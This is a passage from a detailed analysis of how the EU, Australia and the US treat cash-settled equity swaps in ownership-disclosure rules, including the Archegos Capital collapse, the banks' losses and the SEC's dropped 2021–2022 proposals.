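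Under this rule, an investor must add up all its contracts, so it cannot avoid disclosure by dividing its position among several contracts or dealers. Schaeffler could not have kept a 28 percent position in Continental private by dividing it into blocks of less than 3 percent. LVMH already owned 4.9 percent of Hermès, so its first large swap in 2008 would have taken it past 5 percent two years before it told the market.

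The investor uses delta to convert each cash-settled derivative into shares:

shares counted = shares owned + (delta × shares in the contract)

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/761* sets delta at 1 for contracts whose value moves one for one with the share price, such as an ordinary total return swap. In the following example, an investor owns 2 million of a company's 100 million shares and also has a cash-settled derivative on 4 million.

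| Derivative | Calculation, in millions of shares | Reportable position |
|---|---|---|
| Total return swap, delta 1 | 2 + (1 × 4) = 6 | 6.0% |
| Call option, delta 0.5 | 2 + (0.5 × 4) = 4 | 4.0% |
| The same option after the share price rises, delta 0.8 | 2 + (0.8 × 4) = 5.2 | 5.2% |

The option holder crosses 5 percent without trading. Britain's 2009 rule also used delta, and investors had to use an option's delta as of the end of the trading day (Arnold & Porter, *New disclosure regime for contracts for difference*, 2009). Before Britain left the EU, the Financial Conduct Authority, the FSA's successor, wrote the European formula into its own rules (FCA, 2019).

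Because dealers also use delta to size their hedges, the calculation approximates how many shares the contract has taken off the market. But it can understate the position an investor may soon have. With a delta of 0.1, cash-settled options on 20 million shares count as only 2 million shares, or 2 percent of the company, which is below both the British and the EU thresholds. If the share price rises and delta reaches 0.5, the investor has a reportable position of 10 percent.

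The directive also requires member states to make it possible to suspend an investor's votes for failing to report a major holding, although they may limit this to the most serious breaches. Judge Kaplan could not impose this sanction in the CSX case because of US precedent. The sanction matters most to investors who want to convert swaps into shares and vote them, and has little effect on those who only want the swap's profits, because they have no votes to suspend.

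### The Australian Takeovers Panel and Pentwater's swap

Australia's Takeovers Panel, which settles disputes over bids, dealt with this problem before either European rule. In March 2005 the commodities company Glencore owned 4.9 percent of Austral Coal, a takeover target. Glencore agreed a cash-settled swap with Credit Suisse First Boston, which immediately began buying Austral shares as a hedge. Mondaq's *Equity swaps* reports that the Panel, and then a second panel on review, found "unacceptable circumstances," the legal ground for it to intervene. The Federal Court later set these decisions aside, and Parliament widened the Panel's powers in 2007.

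The Panel issued guidance on equity derivatives in 2008 and revised it in 2021. The main change, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Takeovers Panel draws clearer lines for equity derivative disclosure*, was that the Panel now expected disclosure whether or not anyone was attempting a takeover. Most respondents to the Panel's consultation supported this, though two had practical concerns (Takeovers Panel, 2021).

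The Takeovers Panel's *Guidance Note 20* says that the investor can affect how many shares are available to others, because the investor gives the dealer an incentive to buy shares and later controls when that incentive ends. It does not treat the investor as the owner of the dealer's hedge shares. Kaplan had noticed the same power at CSX, but he was applying a test of ownership, whereas the Panel asks only whether secrecy could harm an informed market for control.

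Under guidance from Australia's Takeovers Panel, an investor should give notice within two business days when its combined position in shares and derivatives reaches 5 percent, and again after each change of at least 1 percentage point. It should list offsetting short positions separately and give the relevant prices and, if it knows, how far the dealer has hedged, but it does not have to name the dealer. The guidance is not binding, but if an investor has gained from not disclosing its position, the Panel can order it to sell shares or cancel its contracts.

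On August 21, 2026, Steadfast, an Australian network of insurance brokers, agreed to a takeover at A$6.00 a share by the insurance group Amwins and the investment firms Dragoneer and KKR. *Steadfast discloses US firm's swap over 60.6 million shares* (Wood, 2026) reported that the Florida investment manager Pentwater Capital had then disclosed a cash-settled swap on 60,634,093 shares. Those shares made up 5.45 percent of Steadfast's 1,111,991,628 shares and were worth about A$364 million at the offer price. Pentwater reported no offsetting short positions and said it had made no previous disclosures.

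Other shareholders had a reason to want to know about Pentwater's position, although Pentwater may have been betting only that the deal would go through, as Perry had with the Mylan merger. A takeover of this type needs 75 percent of the votes cast, so if holders of 60 percent of the shares vote, those with 15 percent of the company can block it. Pentwater's exposure was more than a third of that, and it might have been able to exchange the swap for shares.

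The notice gave the reference price as "not applicable," so readers could not work out how much Pentwater stood to gain. The guidance also did not require Pentwater to identify the bank that might be holding, and voting, the hedge shares.

### Australia's new statute

The new law received Royal Assent on December 4, 2025, and took effect a year later. Under it, an investor has a "deemed economic interest" in the shares its derivatives reference, and these shares now count toward the 5 percent disclosure threshold along with actual shares. Failing to file is an offense, and an investor may have to compensate people who lose money as a result, according to *Substantial holding disclosure and tracing requirements* (2026), a guide from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. Compensation could help shareholders who sold without knowing who was buying, the group whose losses the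 American courts set aside in the CSX case.

In Australia, ASIC's *Relevant interests and deemed economic interests* (2026) instructs investors to count every share referenced by a cash-settled derivative, whatever the derivative's delta. The investor in the table would have to report 6 percent with either the swap or the option. An option on 20 million shares with a delta of 0.1 would count as 20 million shares.

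ASIC first proposed using delta, but its summary of responses (ASIC, 2026) explains that investors objected to calculating it every day and that smaller firms would have had to buy the figures from outside providers. Using the full number is simpler and gives earlier warning of large option positions, but some respondents pointed out that it can overstate an investor's exposure. It also makes international comparison harder. *ASIC finalises beneficial ownership disclosure rules* (2026), by the compliance software company FundApps, notes that Britain and New Zealand both use delta, so the same option can produce different percentages in different countries.

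The statute also attributes a derivative to anyone who has the power to dispose of it, even informally, and to anyone with more than 20 percent of the votes in the company that holds it. ASIC can order a person to reveal derivative positions, while a listed company can ask only about interests in actual shares.

Dealers serving clients are exempt if their derivatives are not reasonably capable of giving them influence over the company. They must publish a separate statement once their holding, including the exempt positions, passes 20 percent. This limit is high, but the client on the other side of a large swap must normally file at 5 percent.

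Australian law generally prohibits anyone from acquiring more than 20 percent of a company's votes except through a takeover bid or another permitted route. The new law concerns disclosure only, so deemed economic interests do not count toward that limit. An investor can therefore own 19 percent of the shares and openly add swaps on another 15 percent, although the Panel may still find the combined position unacceptable. The swaps can also prevent a rival from completing a takeover, because a bidder needs 90 percent of the shares before it can force the remaining holders to sell, and the dealer may keep 15 percent as a hedge.

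#### Baskets of shares

Investors can also get exposure to one company through a derivative on a basket of shares. Under the European regulation, they need not count this exposure if the company makes up less than 20 percent of the basket's value and the exposure is less than 1 percent of the company's votes. They also need not add several baskets together when applying these limits.

Australia's limits are more generous. A basket counts as zero if the company makes up less than 30 percent of its value and the investor's exposure through it is below 5 percent of the company's shares. ASIC had proposed 20 percent instead of 30, but raised it because a few large companies dominate the Australian market. It rejected a rule for adding baskets together because it considered the rule too complex.

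This seems to leave a gap. If a company had 100 million shares at $50 each, an investor could enter into three swaps, each on a basket in which 4.9 million of the company's shares make up 29 percent of the value. Each basket would also contain about $600 million of other shares, which the investor could sell short to remove most of their price risk. The investor would have exposure to 14.7 percent of the company, and none of it would count under the formula. The short sales would make this expensive, and ASIC might challenge such an obvious arrangement. The basket exemption ends when the investor becomes a bidder, but the investor would already have built the position by then.

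### Evidence on what the rules changed

The increase in British filings that Hu and Black cited came from the earlier rule for companies under offer. The increase suggests that the rule led some investors to disclose positions they would not otherwise have reported, but more filings do not necessarily mean more accurate prices or more competition between bidders.

The FSA conducted its studies before the 2009 rule, so they could not measure its effects. A simple comparison of share prices or takeovers before and after the rule would not isolate those effects, because the rule began during the financial crisis, when both were changing for other reasons. Avoidance is even harder to measure because an investor who stops at 2.9 percent does not file.

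Australia may provide a cleaner comparison. Respondents asked ASIC to review the new system within three to six months, but ASIC promised only to monitor how the rules work. Its detailed instrument expires after five years unless it is renewed. Investors may use adapted versions of the old forms until June 2027, according to ASIC (2026). This will make the first notices harder to compare.

### Objections and replies

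Three industry bodies opposed counting cash-settled derivatives in Australia, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 21, 2025-26* (2025). They argued that compliance would cost too much for little benefit, since fund managers and pension funds do not use these contracts to influence companies. Most funds probably do not, but passive investors who own 5 percent of the actual shares also have to file. ASIC reduced the cost by dropping delta and exempting derivatives on major indexes, but it had no power to delay the start date.

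One of the three, the Australian Financial Markets Association, also warned that the new notices would create "more noise" and obscure who controls a company's votes (Libatique, 2026, *Derivative holdings set to come out of the shadows*). It objected especially to the separate reporting of three categories of derivative, which requires an investor to disclose a shift of 1 percentage point between them even when its total position stays the same. Some of these notices will be trivial, but others will usefully reveal that an investor has switched from a cash-settled contract to one that delivers shares, as LVMH did. ASIC's decision to ignore delta strengthens the complaint, because an investor may now report a 20 percent position based on options that are unlikely ever to pay out.

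The Law Council of Australia considered the statute unnecessary because the Panel's guidance already worked. Pentwater's notice gives this view some support, since Pentwater filed it before the law took effect. But one investor's compliance does not show whether others stayed silent, and the Panel can make orders only after it finds unacceptable circumstances.

Two of the bodies instead wanted stronger rules against market manipulation. Those rules would apply only after provable misconduct, and an investor can build a large hidden stake without manipulating the price.

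Disclosure can also reduce the reward for finding an undervalued company. Suppose an investor works out that a $50 share is worth $60 and wants exposure to 12 million shares. If it can build the whole position secretly at $50, it stands to gain $120 million. If it has to disclose after 5 million shares and the price rises to $55, it gains $50 million on the first part and $35 million on the rest, for a total of $85 million. Gaining $35 million less might discourage some research. However, an investor who buys shares directly faces the same reduction, so this supports a higher threshold for everyone and does little to justify special treatment for swaps. Part of that $35 million also goes to shareholders who would otherwise have sold too cheaply.

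In *Disclosure regulation of cash-settled equity derivatives*, Kettunen and Ringe favor basing disclosure rules on the investor's intentions. This could spare passive funds much of the cost, but regulators would again have to establish what an investor intended, often years later and, as with LVMH, from conflicting accounts.

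## The collapse of Archegos Capital Management

Archegos Capital Management, the New York family office of the investor Bill Hwang, used swaps on a far larger scale than Perry, TCI or LVMH. By March 2021 it had an estimated $160 billion of exposure on about $36 billion of its own capital. In several listed companies, its exposure equaled more than half the shares available to trade. When prices fell, Archegos collapsed within a week, and its banks lost more than $10 billion. A jury later convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, but neither prosecutors nor the SEC accused him of breaking the ownership disclosure rules.

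### How the position grew

Hwang had run a hedge fund firm called Tiger Asia. In 2012 he pleaded guilty on its behalf in an insider trading case. He then returned his clients' money and turned the firm into a family office, which invested only his own fortune and did not have to register as an investment adviser.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos had $1.6 billion of capital and $10.2 billion of gross exposure, the sum of its long and short positions, at the end of March 2020. By January 1, 2021, it had $7.7 billion of capital and $54 billion of exposure. On March 22, it had over $36 billion of capital and over $160 billion of exposure.

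Over the same year, Hwang moved out of very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and into smaller American media companies and Chinese companies listed in New York. The table lists the positions that the SEC reported as a percentage of the company, counting both actual shares and swaps.

| Company | Shares, July 1, 2020 | Shares, March 22, 2021 | Value, March 22, 2021 | Share of company |
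|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViacomCBS | 49.3 million | 286 million | $28.6 billion | over 50% |
| Tencent Music | 59.0 million | 326 million | $10.0 billion | over 45% |
| GSX Techedu | 19.3 million | 101 million | $8.5 billion | over 70% |
| Discovery, Class A | 3.0 million | 100 million | $7.5 billion | over 60% |
| iQIYI | 67.2 million | 225 million | $6.3 billion | over 50% |
| Discovery, Class C | 1.3 million | 91 million | $6.0 billion | over 30% |

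The percentages rely on Archegos's own estimates of how many shares were available to trade, so they may overstate its share of each company as a whole.

Archegos had no outside investors, so its capital grew through gains on its positions, and its swaps let it reinvest those gains without closing the positions. Credit Suisse, one of its main banks, had a standard margin rate of 7.5 percent for Archegos, so a swap on $1 billion of shares required a deposit of $75 million. If the shares rose 10 percent, the bank owed Archegos $100 million, which Archegos could withdraw at once. This was enough for the deposit on swaps for another $1.3 billion of shares. The bank would then buy shares to hedge the new swaps, which tended to raise the price again.

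Hwang understood that his own buying raised share prices. In June 2020 an analyst asked him whether a rise in ViacomCBS's share price was a sign of strength. He replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." According to the SEC, he and his head trader, William Tomita, knew that trading more than 10 to 15 percent of a company's daily volume would push up its price. Archegos often traded over 20 percent, and on March 18, 2021, it accounted for more than half of the trading in the online fashion company Farfetch. It also bought heavily in the last half hour of the trading day, because banks calculated margin from closing prices. ViacomCBS rose from about $40 in early January to $100 on March 22, then closed at $41.71 a month after the collapse.

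### How it avoided public filings

Archegos would first buy a company's shares, then switch to swaps as its holding approached 5 percent. Its chief risk officer, Scott Becker, circulated a daily report to make sure the shares stayed below that threshold. The trade magazine Financial Advisor found the same account in the criminal indictment. Judge Kaplan had treated similar conduct by TCI as evidence of a scheme to evade reporting. The SEC described Archegos's practice in its complaint but did not allege a violation of Section 13(d).

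Form 13F did not reveal the positions either, because swaps made up the vast majority of Archegos's bets on rising prices. The shares that banks bought to hedge those swaps appeared only under the banks' names.

Archegos spread its swaps across about a dozen banks. Inner City Press reported that when Hwang prepared for trial, he sought documents from eleven: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of Montreal, Credit Suisse, UBS, Nomura, MUFG, Mizuho, Macquarie, Jefferies and Deutsche Bank. Each bank could see its own contracts with Archegos but little or nothing of the other banks' contracts.

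### What Archegos told its banks

By the second half of 2020, several banks had reached their limits on Archegos's exposure to particular companies, and some were asking for more margin. Hwang told his staff to get the limits raised without revealing the full portfolio, which they could do only by lying.

Becker and Tomita usually told banks that the largest position came to 35 percent of Archegos's capital. Patrick Halligan, the chief financial officer, had taught Becker around 2018 to give this figure whether or not it was true. Becker gave it to one bank in October 2020, when the two largest positions were 80 and 70 percent of capital. In November, Tomita and Becker told another bank that the figure was 30 percent, when the ViacomCBS position was 98 percent. Becker also named Amazon, Netflix and Alphabet as typical holdings, though none was among the ten largest. He said that Archegos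 could sell everything within two weeks, though it estimated internally that selling its largest positions would take months.

Some bank employees suspected from public filings that Archegos held large positions through swaps at other banks. On February 18, 2021, one of them asked Tomita how much exposure Archegos had elsewhere to GSX, a Chinese tutoring company. Tomita answered that Archegos was not a disclosed holder. The employee pointed out that this did not rule out swaps, and that the disclosed holders of GSX were mostly banks, which would be buying shares to hedge such contracts. The employee feared that Archegos might have almost 20 percent of the company; the true figure was about 59 percent. Tomita attributed the banks' holdings to other clients, and the bank let Archegos add to its position. Staff at a second bank had asked much the same question the previous December and received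 the same answer.

Two banks also used their contracts to limit Archegos's total position in a company. One required Archegos to confirm, for every swap, that its shares and derivatives in the company together came to less than 5 percent. Halligan signed these confirmations, some of which were false. The other bank set the limit at 5 percent in 2015 and raised it to 20 percent in December 2020. When Hwang signed the new version, Archegos was already far above 20 percent in several companies. The clauses covered almost exactly the same holdings as the British and European disclosure rules, but the banks relied on Archegos to report its own total.

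### What Credit Suisse knew

After losing $5.5 billion, Credit Suisse paid the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the results as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The investigators thought it likely that Archegos had deceived the bank. They also concluded that the bank had enough information to see the danger at least six months before the default.

Much of the problem began in 2019, when Archegos asked for cheaper terms and the bank cut its standard margin on swaps from an average of about 20 percent to 7.5 percent. The cut was defensible at the time because Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held in another account at the bank, and because the bank kept the right to demand more margin at three days' notice. Within a year, however, most of the swaps were bets on rising prices, and the bank left the lower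 rate in place.

The contract terms made this worse. Credit Suisse fixed the deposit in dollars when a swap began, and the swaps usually ran for two years without resetting. If the shares doubled in price, a deposit worth 7.5 percent of the position fell to 3.75 percent. By September 2020 the average deposit had fallen to 5.9 percent. In August 2020 the bank's engineers had proposed a $150,000 software change that would have raised margins periodically, but nobody approved it, according to *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*, an article on *Risk* magazine's website.

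The bank's own systems detected the risk. The bank had set a $20 million limit on its potential loss from an Archegos default, as estimated by a statistical model, but by August 2020 the estimate was close to $530 million. In a simulated market crash, the bank stood to lose more than three times its $250 million limit for that scenario. Managers responded by testing Archegos against a milder scenario called "Bad Week". In February 2021, just after lowering Archegos's credit rating, they raised the limit on the model's estimate to $50 million and the limit for the simulated crash to $500 million.

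That month, engineers calculated that Archegos would owe $3 billion more margin on its swaps than the bank held if the swaps followed the rules that already applied to its share account. The manager in charge of risk for this business, who had previously handled sales to Archegos, asked for a less demanding formula, and an analyst produced one that required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal and canceled three calls about it. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains on its swaps. The bank was legally obliged to pay, but it didn't demand more margin at the same time, although it could have.

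Credit Suisse also had good reason to think that other banks held the same positions. Archegos had said that its portfolio there was typical of its whole portfolio, and that it preferred to spread each purchase proportionally across its main banks. Credit Suisse knew the names of six of the others. Its own position with Archegos in one company came to more than 8 percent of the available shares. If the other six banks had positions of the same size, the total would have been about 56 percent. No one seems to have made this calculation, which would have come close to Archegos's true share of several companies.

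Two analysts saw the problem. One wrote on February 18 that if anything went wrong, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously." The next day, the other advised his superiors to assume that Archegos had more of the same shares elsewhere, because it refused to answer specific questions about its other holdings. When a senior committee discussed Archegos on March 8, nobody raised the point. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos had not accepted new terms by the following week, but the bank never collected it.

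The bank earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and expected about $40 million in 2021. Its staff called the right to demand more margin a "nuclear" option because using it might drive the client away. Losing the client would have cost the bank its expected 2021 revenue from Archegos, but its eventual loss was more than 130 times that amount.

### The last week

After the market closed on Monday, March 22, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares, including $1 billion of convertible preferred stock. The company was taking advantage of a high share price that Archegos had helped create.

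On Tuesday, March 23, ViacomCBS shares fell by about 10 percent. Archegos tried to support prices by adding about $2.6 billion of positions, mostly swaps on its largest holdings. Its capital still fell from $36.2 billion to $32.7 billion, and it faced $2.5 billion of margin calls (demands for further deposits) the next day.

On Wednesday, March 24, ViacomCBS priced its new common shares at $85. New US rules for foreign companies pushed down the Chinese shares, and Tencent Music lost about 20 percent. Archegos had almost no cash left. To meet the day's margin calls, Becker asked one bank to return surplus margin and told it that Archegos still had $9 billion in cash. The bank sent $248 million. By evening Archegos's capital was down to $16.9 billion, and it expected calls of $10.7 billion the next morning. It told Credit Suisse that it had $20 billion of capital but could not pay. Credit Suisse's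 heads of investment banking and risk later recalled first hearing of Archegos that night.

On Thursday, March 25, Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion from Archegos and did not receive it. Archegos's capital fell to $9.2 billion. That evening it told its banks that it still had $70 billion of bets on rising prices and $50 billion of bets on falling ones, and asked them to hold off while it sold slowly. The banks refused. A further fall of about 13 percent in the rising-price bets would have wiped out Archegos's capital unless its bets on falling prices gained. Any bank that waited also risked selling after the others had driven down prices.

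On Friday, March 26, Credit Suisse delivered a default notice, which let it end the swaps and sell the shares it held as hedges. Goldman Sachs organized sales of large blocks, and Credit Suisse joined those in Baidu, Tencent Music and the online retailer Vipshop. It sold just over $3 billion of shares that day, against remaining exposure of about $17 billion.

Over the weekend the banks discussed appointing an independent party to coordinate their sales. Credit Suisse, Nomura and UBS signed an agreement on Sunday, while Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined. Credit Suisse needed until April 22 to sell 97 percent of its exposure.

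| Bank | Loss | Joined the coordinated sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion | Yes |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley | about $1 billion | No |
| UBS | $774 million | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | immaterial | No |
| Deutsche Bank | immaterial | No |
| Wells Fargo | immaterial | Not stated |

Selling quickly probably helped some banks limit their losses, but the margin they held also differed. Credit Suisse's managers had heard that other banks required margin of 15 to 20 percent on Archegos's swaps, while their own average was still below 10 percent that week. If Credit Suisse had collected the extra $3 billion that its engineers calculated in February, it would have lost less than half as much.

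### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Hwang and Halligan with racketeering conspiracy, securities fraud and wire fraud, according to its *Four Charged in Connection with Multibillion-Dollar Collapse of Archegos Capital Management*. The SEC sued Hwang, Halligan, Tomita, Becker and the firm in April 2022. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates other derivatives, brought a parallel case, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*.

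Prosecutors had to persuade the jury that buying shares and swaps on the open market could be manipulation. Before the trial, Morrison Foerster (2024) argued that an earlier decision, *Mulheren*, cast doubt on the prosecutors' theory that a defendant could be convicted even if some of his reasons for trading were lawful. The judge in a 2017 manipulation trial had told jurors that they must find a "sole intent" to create a false impression of the market. Kaplan had faced a similar difficulty because TCI had mixed motives for choosing swaps.

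Tomita testified that Hwang had directed manipulative trading. Under questioning, he also agreed that Oprah Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan Markle had at one point lifted ViacomCBS's share price, according to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*. Hwang's lawyer told the jury that the trading was disastrous but legal.

The financial writer Raines reported that on July 10, 2024, the jury convicted Hwang on 10 of 11 counts and also found Halligan guilty. Hwang received 18 years in prison and Halligan eight. Becker had cooperated with prosecutors and avoided prison.

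Both Hwang and Halligan appealed. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2024) called manipulation "a murky area of the law" but doubted that the appeals would succeed. Winning on manipulation would not necessarily help them with the lies to the banks, which would be fraud under any definition of manipulation. In December 2025 Hwang asked the trial court to cancel his restitution order because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley. He has also asked for a presidential pardon, according to Reuters' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction* reported that he was free on bail with his appeal pending when the request became public in January 2026.

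### The lawsuits against the banks

Investors in seven of the companies sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, alleging that the banks had learned of Archegos's trouble before the public did and used that knowledge to sell first. This would be insider trading only if someone had broken a duty of trust. The investors argued that Archegos's exposure was large enough to make it effectively a controlling shareholder of the companies, and that it broke its resulting duty to them by tipping off the banks.

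At the May 2025 hearing, the Second Circuit judges said that the way Hwang had quietly built his positions might trouble an ordinary investor. They also noted that the SEC allowed total return swaps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025). On September 16 they ruled unanimously for the banks. According to Paul Weiss's summary of the opinion, Archegos was not an insider because it could not vote the shares, influence the companies' decisions or see their internal documents. The banks owed Archegos no duty of trust because they had dealt with it at arm's length and had a contractual right to sell after a default.

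The opinion refers to Archegos's "beneficial ownership of stock," but it uses the phrase loosely to mean economic exposure, not beneficial ownership under Section 13(d).

In a different suit, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo agreed in July 2025 to pay $120 million to former ViacomCBS shareholders, who said the banks had concealed conflicts of interest, Stempel reported for Reuters.

Regulators in Britain and the United States also acted against Credit Suisse. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) said in its final notice that staff in the United States had negotiated and overseen the Archegos swaps, which the bank booked in British companies. The PRA and the Federal Reserve both sharply criticized how the bank had run the business, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*. Credit Suisse dismissed many employees and imposed financial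 penalties on several of them.

### Did Archegos want control?

Nothing in the SEC's complaint or Credit Suisse's investigation suggests that Archegos sought control of any company. They describe no request for board seats, no plan to vote shares and no attempt to take delivery of the banks' hedge shares. According to the SEC, Hwang wanted the share prices to rise.

Some of the shares underlying Archegos's swaps could not have given it control because they carried no votes. These included ViacomCBS's Class B shares, its largest position, and Discovery's Class C shares. At other companies, Archegos could in principle have asked its banks to deliver the shares, as LVMH did with Hermès. But it would then have had to pay for them in full or borrow most of the price, and it had used its capital as margin for more swaps.

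Archegos is therefore weak evidence that undisclosed swaps give investors hidden control of companies. It is much better evidence of how large a position can become before anyone outside the firm works out its total size. An investor who did want control could have built part of such a position in the same way.

### Would disclosure have prevented it?

When the SEC filed its case, chairman Gary Gensler said the swap market needed more transparency and urged banks to stay alert to the risks of their clients, according to Fox Business' *Archegos owner Bill Hwang, former CFO charged with fraud*. The SEC had by then proposed requiring public reports of large swap positions, but it later dropped the rule. Supporters of such reports think they would have warned the banks and other investors. Others think the banks failed at credit control and could have demanded the information themselves.

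The timing supports the case for disclosure, because a British-style rule would have required Archegos to file more than eight months before it collapsed. If 101 million GSX shares were over 70 percent of those available in March 2021, then the 19.3 million that Archegos had in July 2020 were at least 13 percent, assuming the number available had not changed much. The SEC alleges that the bank whose employee asked about GSX would not have let Archegos add to its position if it had known the true size. A public filing would also have been harder to falsify than a private answer, because any bank that had a 10 percent position with Archegos would have known at once that a filing of 5 percent was false.

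Adding swaps to Schedule 13D would still have left a large gap. The US requirement covers only voting shares, so it would not have applied to Archegos's position in non-voting ViacomCBS stock even if Archegos had owned the shares outright. A useful warning would have required a separate report of large swap positions, whether or not the underlying shares carried votes.

The banks' unequal losses are evidence against blaming the lack of public disclosure. None of the banks had public reports of Archegos's positions, and Archegos lied to at least eight of them, yet their losses ranged from almost nothing to $5.5 billion. Differences in how much margin the banks collected and how quickly they sold must explain much of that range. The case for more data is especially weak at Credit Suisse, where managers had ignored or relaxed nearly every limit that Archegos broke and might have treated a public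 filing the same way. When Archegos refused to describe its other holdings, the bank could also have declined new swaps until it did.

This argument is convincing for the banks but not for other shareholders. They had no contract with Archegos, so they could not raise its margin or ask about its positions. Associated Press' *Billionaire hedge funder sipped a drink as he was found criminally responsible* (2024) put their losses at $100 billion. That figure needs care because much of the lost value existed only because Archegos had pushed prices up, and anyone who sold before the collapse gained from the higher prices. But people who bought ViacomCBS at $90 had no way to learn that one heavily indebted investor was behind much of the demand. Better credit control would have protected them only indirectly, by making Archegos smaller.

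The market for these contracts has kept growing. Equity swaps at the largest US banks grew by 16 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to a notional amount of $5.5 trillion (Buttle, 2026, *Equity swaps notional jumps by record $766bn at US G-Sibs*). Archegos's entire $160 billion would be about 3 percent of that total. The total does not show how much any one client holds or which companies' shares the swaps cover.

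## The SEC's 2023 amendments and the swap reporting rule it dropped

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC the power to require reports of large swap positions, but the SEC still had not used it when Archegos collapsed more than ten years later. Within a year of the collapse, the SEC proposed one rule that would have made large swap positions public and another that would have treated some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares. It adopted neither. The amendments it did adopt, in October 2023, mostly make shareholders above 5 percent file sooner. An investor who holds only cash-settled swaps normally still files nothing.

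### What Congress allowed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act added Section 13(o) to the Securities Exchange Act. Under this section, trading a security-based swap makes someone a beneficial owner of the underlying shares only to the extent that the SEC has adopted a rule to that effect. A security-based swap is a swap on a single security or a narrow group of securities, such as a total return swap on one company's shares. Before adopting a rule, the SEC must consult bank regulators and the Treasury Secretary. It must also find both that the swap provides "incidents of ownership comparable to direct ownership" of the shares and that counting it is necessary to achieve the purposes of the disclosure law.

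The SEC would find it hard to make the finding about ownership for a standard cash-settled swap, which gives the investor no power to vote or sell the shares. It would have to rely on indirect influence, such as a dealer's wish to please its client, and the CSX trial produced mixed evidence of that.

Section 13(o) also threatened the rules that already existed. It took effect on July 16, 2011, and from then on a swap could count only under a rule backed by the new findings. If the SEC had done nothing, an investor whose swap let it vote the dealer's shares might have argued that it owned none of them. The SEC (2011) therefore made the findings and readopted Rule 13d-3 unchanged. It explained that a swap could still lead to beneficial ownership in three situations:

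- The swap gives the investor power over the voting or sale of the shares, or the investor gets that power in connection with it.
- The investor uses the swap as part of a plan or scheme to evade reporting.
- The swap gives the investor a right to acquire the shares.

The list does not include economic exposure alone. The SEC wanted to keep its existing rules in force and did not try to extend them.

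Section 10B(d), from the same Act, is much easier to use. It lets the SEC require anyone who trades security-based swaps to report their positions in the swaps, the underlying securities and related instruments. The SEC does not have to find that a swap resembles ownership, because reporting under this section does not make anyone an owner.

### A public report of large swap positions

On December 15, 2021, the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1 under that power. Anyone with a large enough swap position would have had to file a new form, Schedule 10B, which the SEC planned to make public. The form would have shown who the investor was, the size of its swap position, and its holdings of the underlying shares and related instruments.

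For swaps on shares, the threshold was a gross notional amount of $300 million or more than 5 percent of the class, whichever was lower, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds. The gross amount adds long and short positions together, according to a summary on JD Supra. An investor with $200 million of long swaps on a company and $100 million of short ones would have had to file, even though its net exposure was only $100 million. The dollar limit was the lower of the two for any company worth more than $6 billion. At a company worth $100 billion, it equaled 0.3 percent of the shares.

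The form would have been due on the first business day after the trade that took the position over the threshold, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Hunton's *Large Security-Based Swap Position Reporting* noted that the investor would have had one business day to report any material change, including a rise or fall of 10 percent in the position. Rule 10B-1 would have applied regardless of the investor's purpose or whether the shares carried votes, so it would have covered Archegos's position in non-voting ViacomCBS stock, which Schedule 13D did not cover.

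Much of the SEC's explanation concerned credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults on its debt. A lender that has bought enough of this protection can gain more from a default than it loses on its loan, so it may vote against a rescue. The SEC thought that the company and its other investors could protect themselves if they knew about such a position. The lender's position resembles Perry's empty voting at Mylan, but it has little to do with building a stake in secret, which was what activist funds cared about. A summary for them on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance warned that investors could no longer build significant positions through cash-settled swaps without an SEC filing.

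Since November 8, 2021, the SEC has required the parties to security-based swaps to report each trade to a data repository. The data released publicly since February 2022 leaves out the parties' names, so other investors cannot use it to add up one client's contracts with several banks. Regulators can in principle do that from the full records, so Rule 10B-1 would mainly have helped the public, by disclosing holders' names with their total positions.

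### The proposal to count derivatives as ownership

Two months later, the SEC proposed changing the ownership test itself. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 in favor, with Hester Peirce dissenting, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes Rule Amendments Related to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2022). Under proposed Rule 13d-3(e), someone who held a cash-settled derivative with the purpose or effect of changing or influencing control of the company would have counted as the beneficial owner of the underlying shares. The rule would not have applied to a passive fund with an identical contract.

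The SEC relied on several of the possibilities that Judge Winter had doubted in the CSX case, including that a dealer might vote its hedge shares as its client wished or sell them to the client. It could also point to its own case against First City Financial, which bought 4.9 percent of Ashland Oil in the 1980s. The brokerage Bear Stearns then agreed to buy more shares on First City's behalf and sell them to it later. A court found that First City had deliberately tried to get around the disclosure law. The case is good evidence that investors "park" shares with brokers, but First City and Bear Stearns had an agreement, and the existing rules were enough to deal with it.

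The SEC also compared cash-settled derivatives with options to buy actual shares, which count toward the disclosure threshold immediately if the investor acquired them to influence control. It argued that a cash-settled contract held for the same purpose raises the same concern, but acknowledged that only the option holder will eventually be entitled to the shares.

The proposal included a formula for the number of shares:

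shares counted = the larger of (shares in the contract × delta) and (notional amount ÷ share price × delta)

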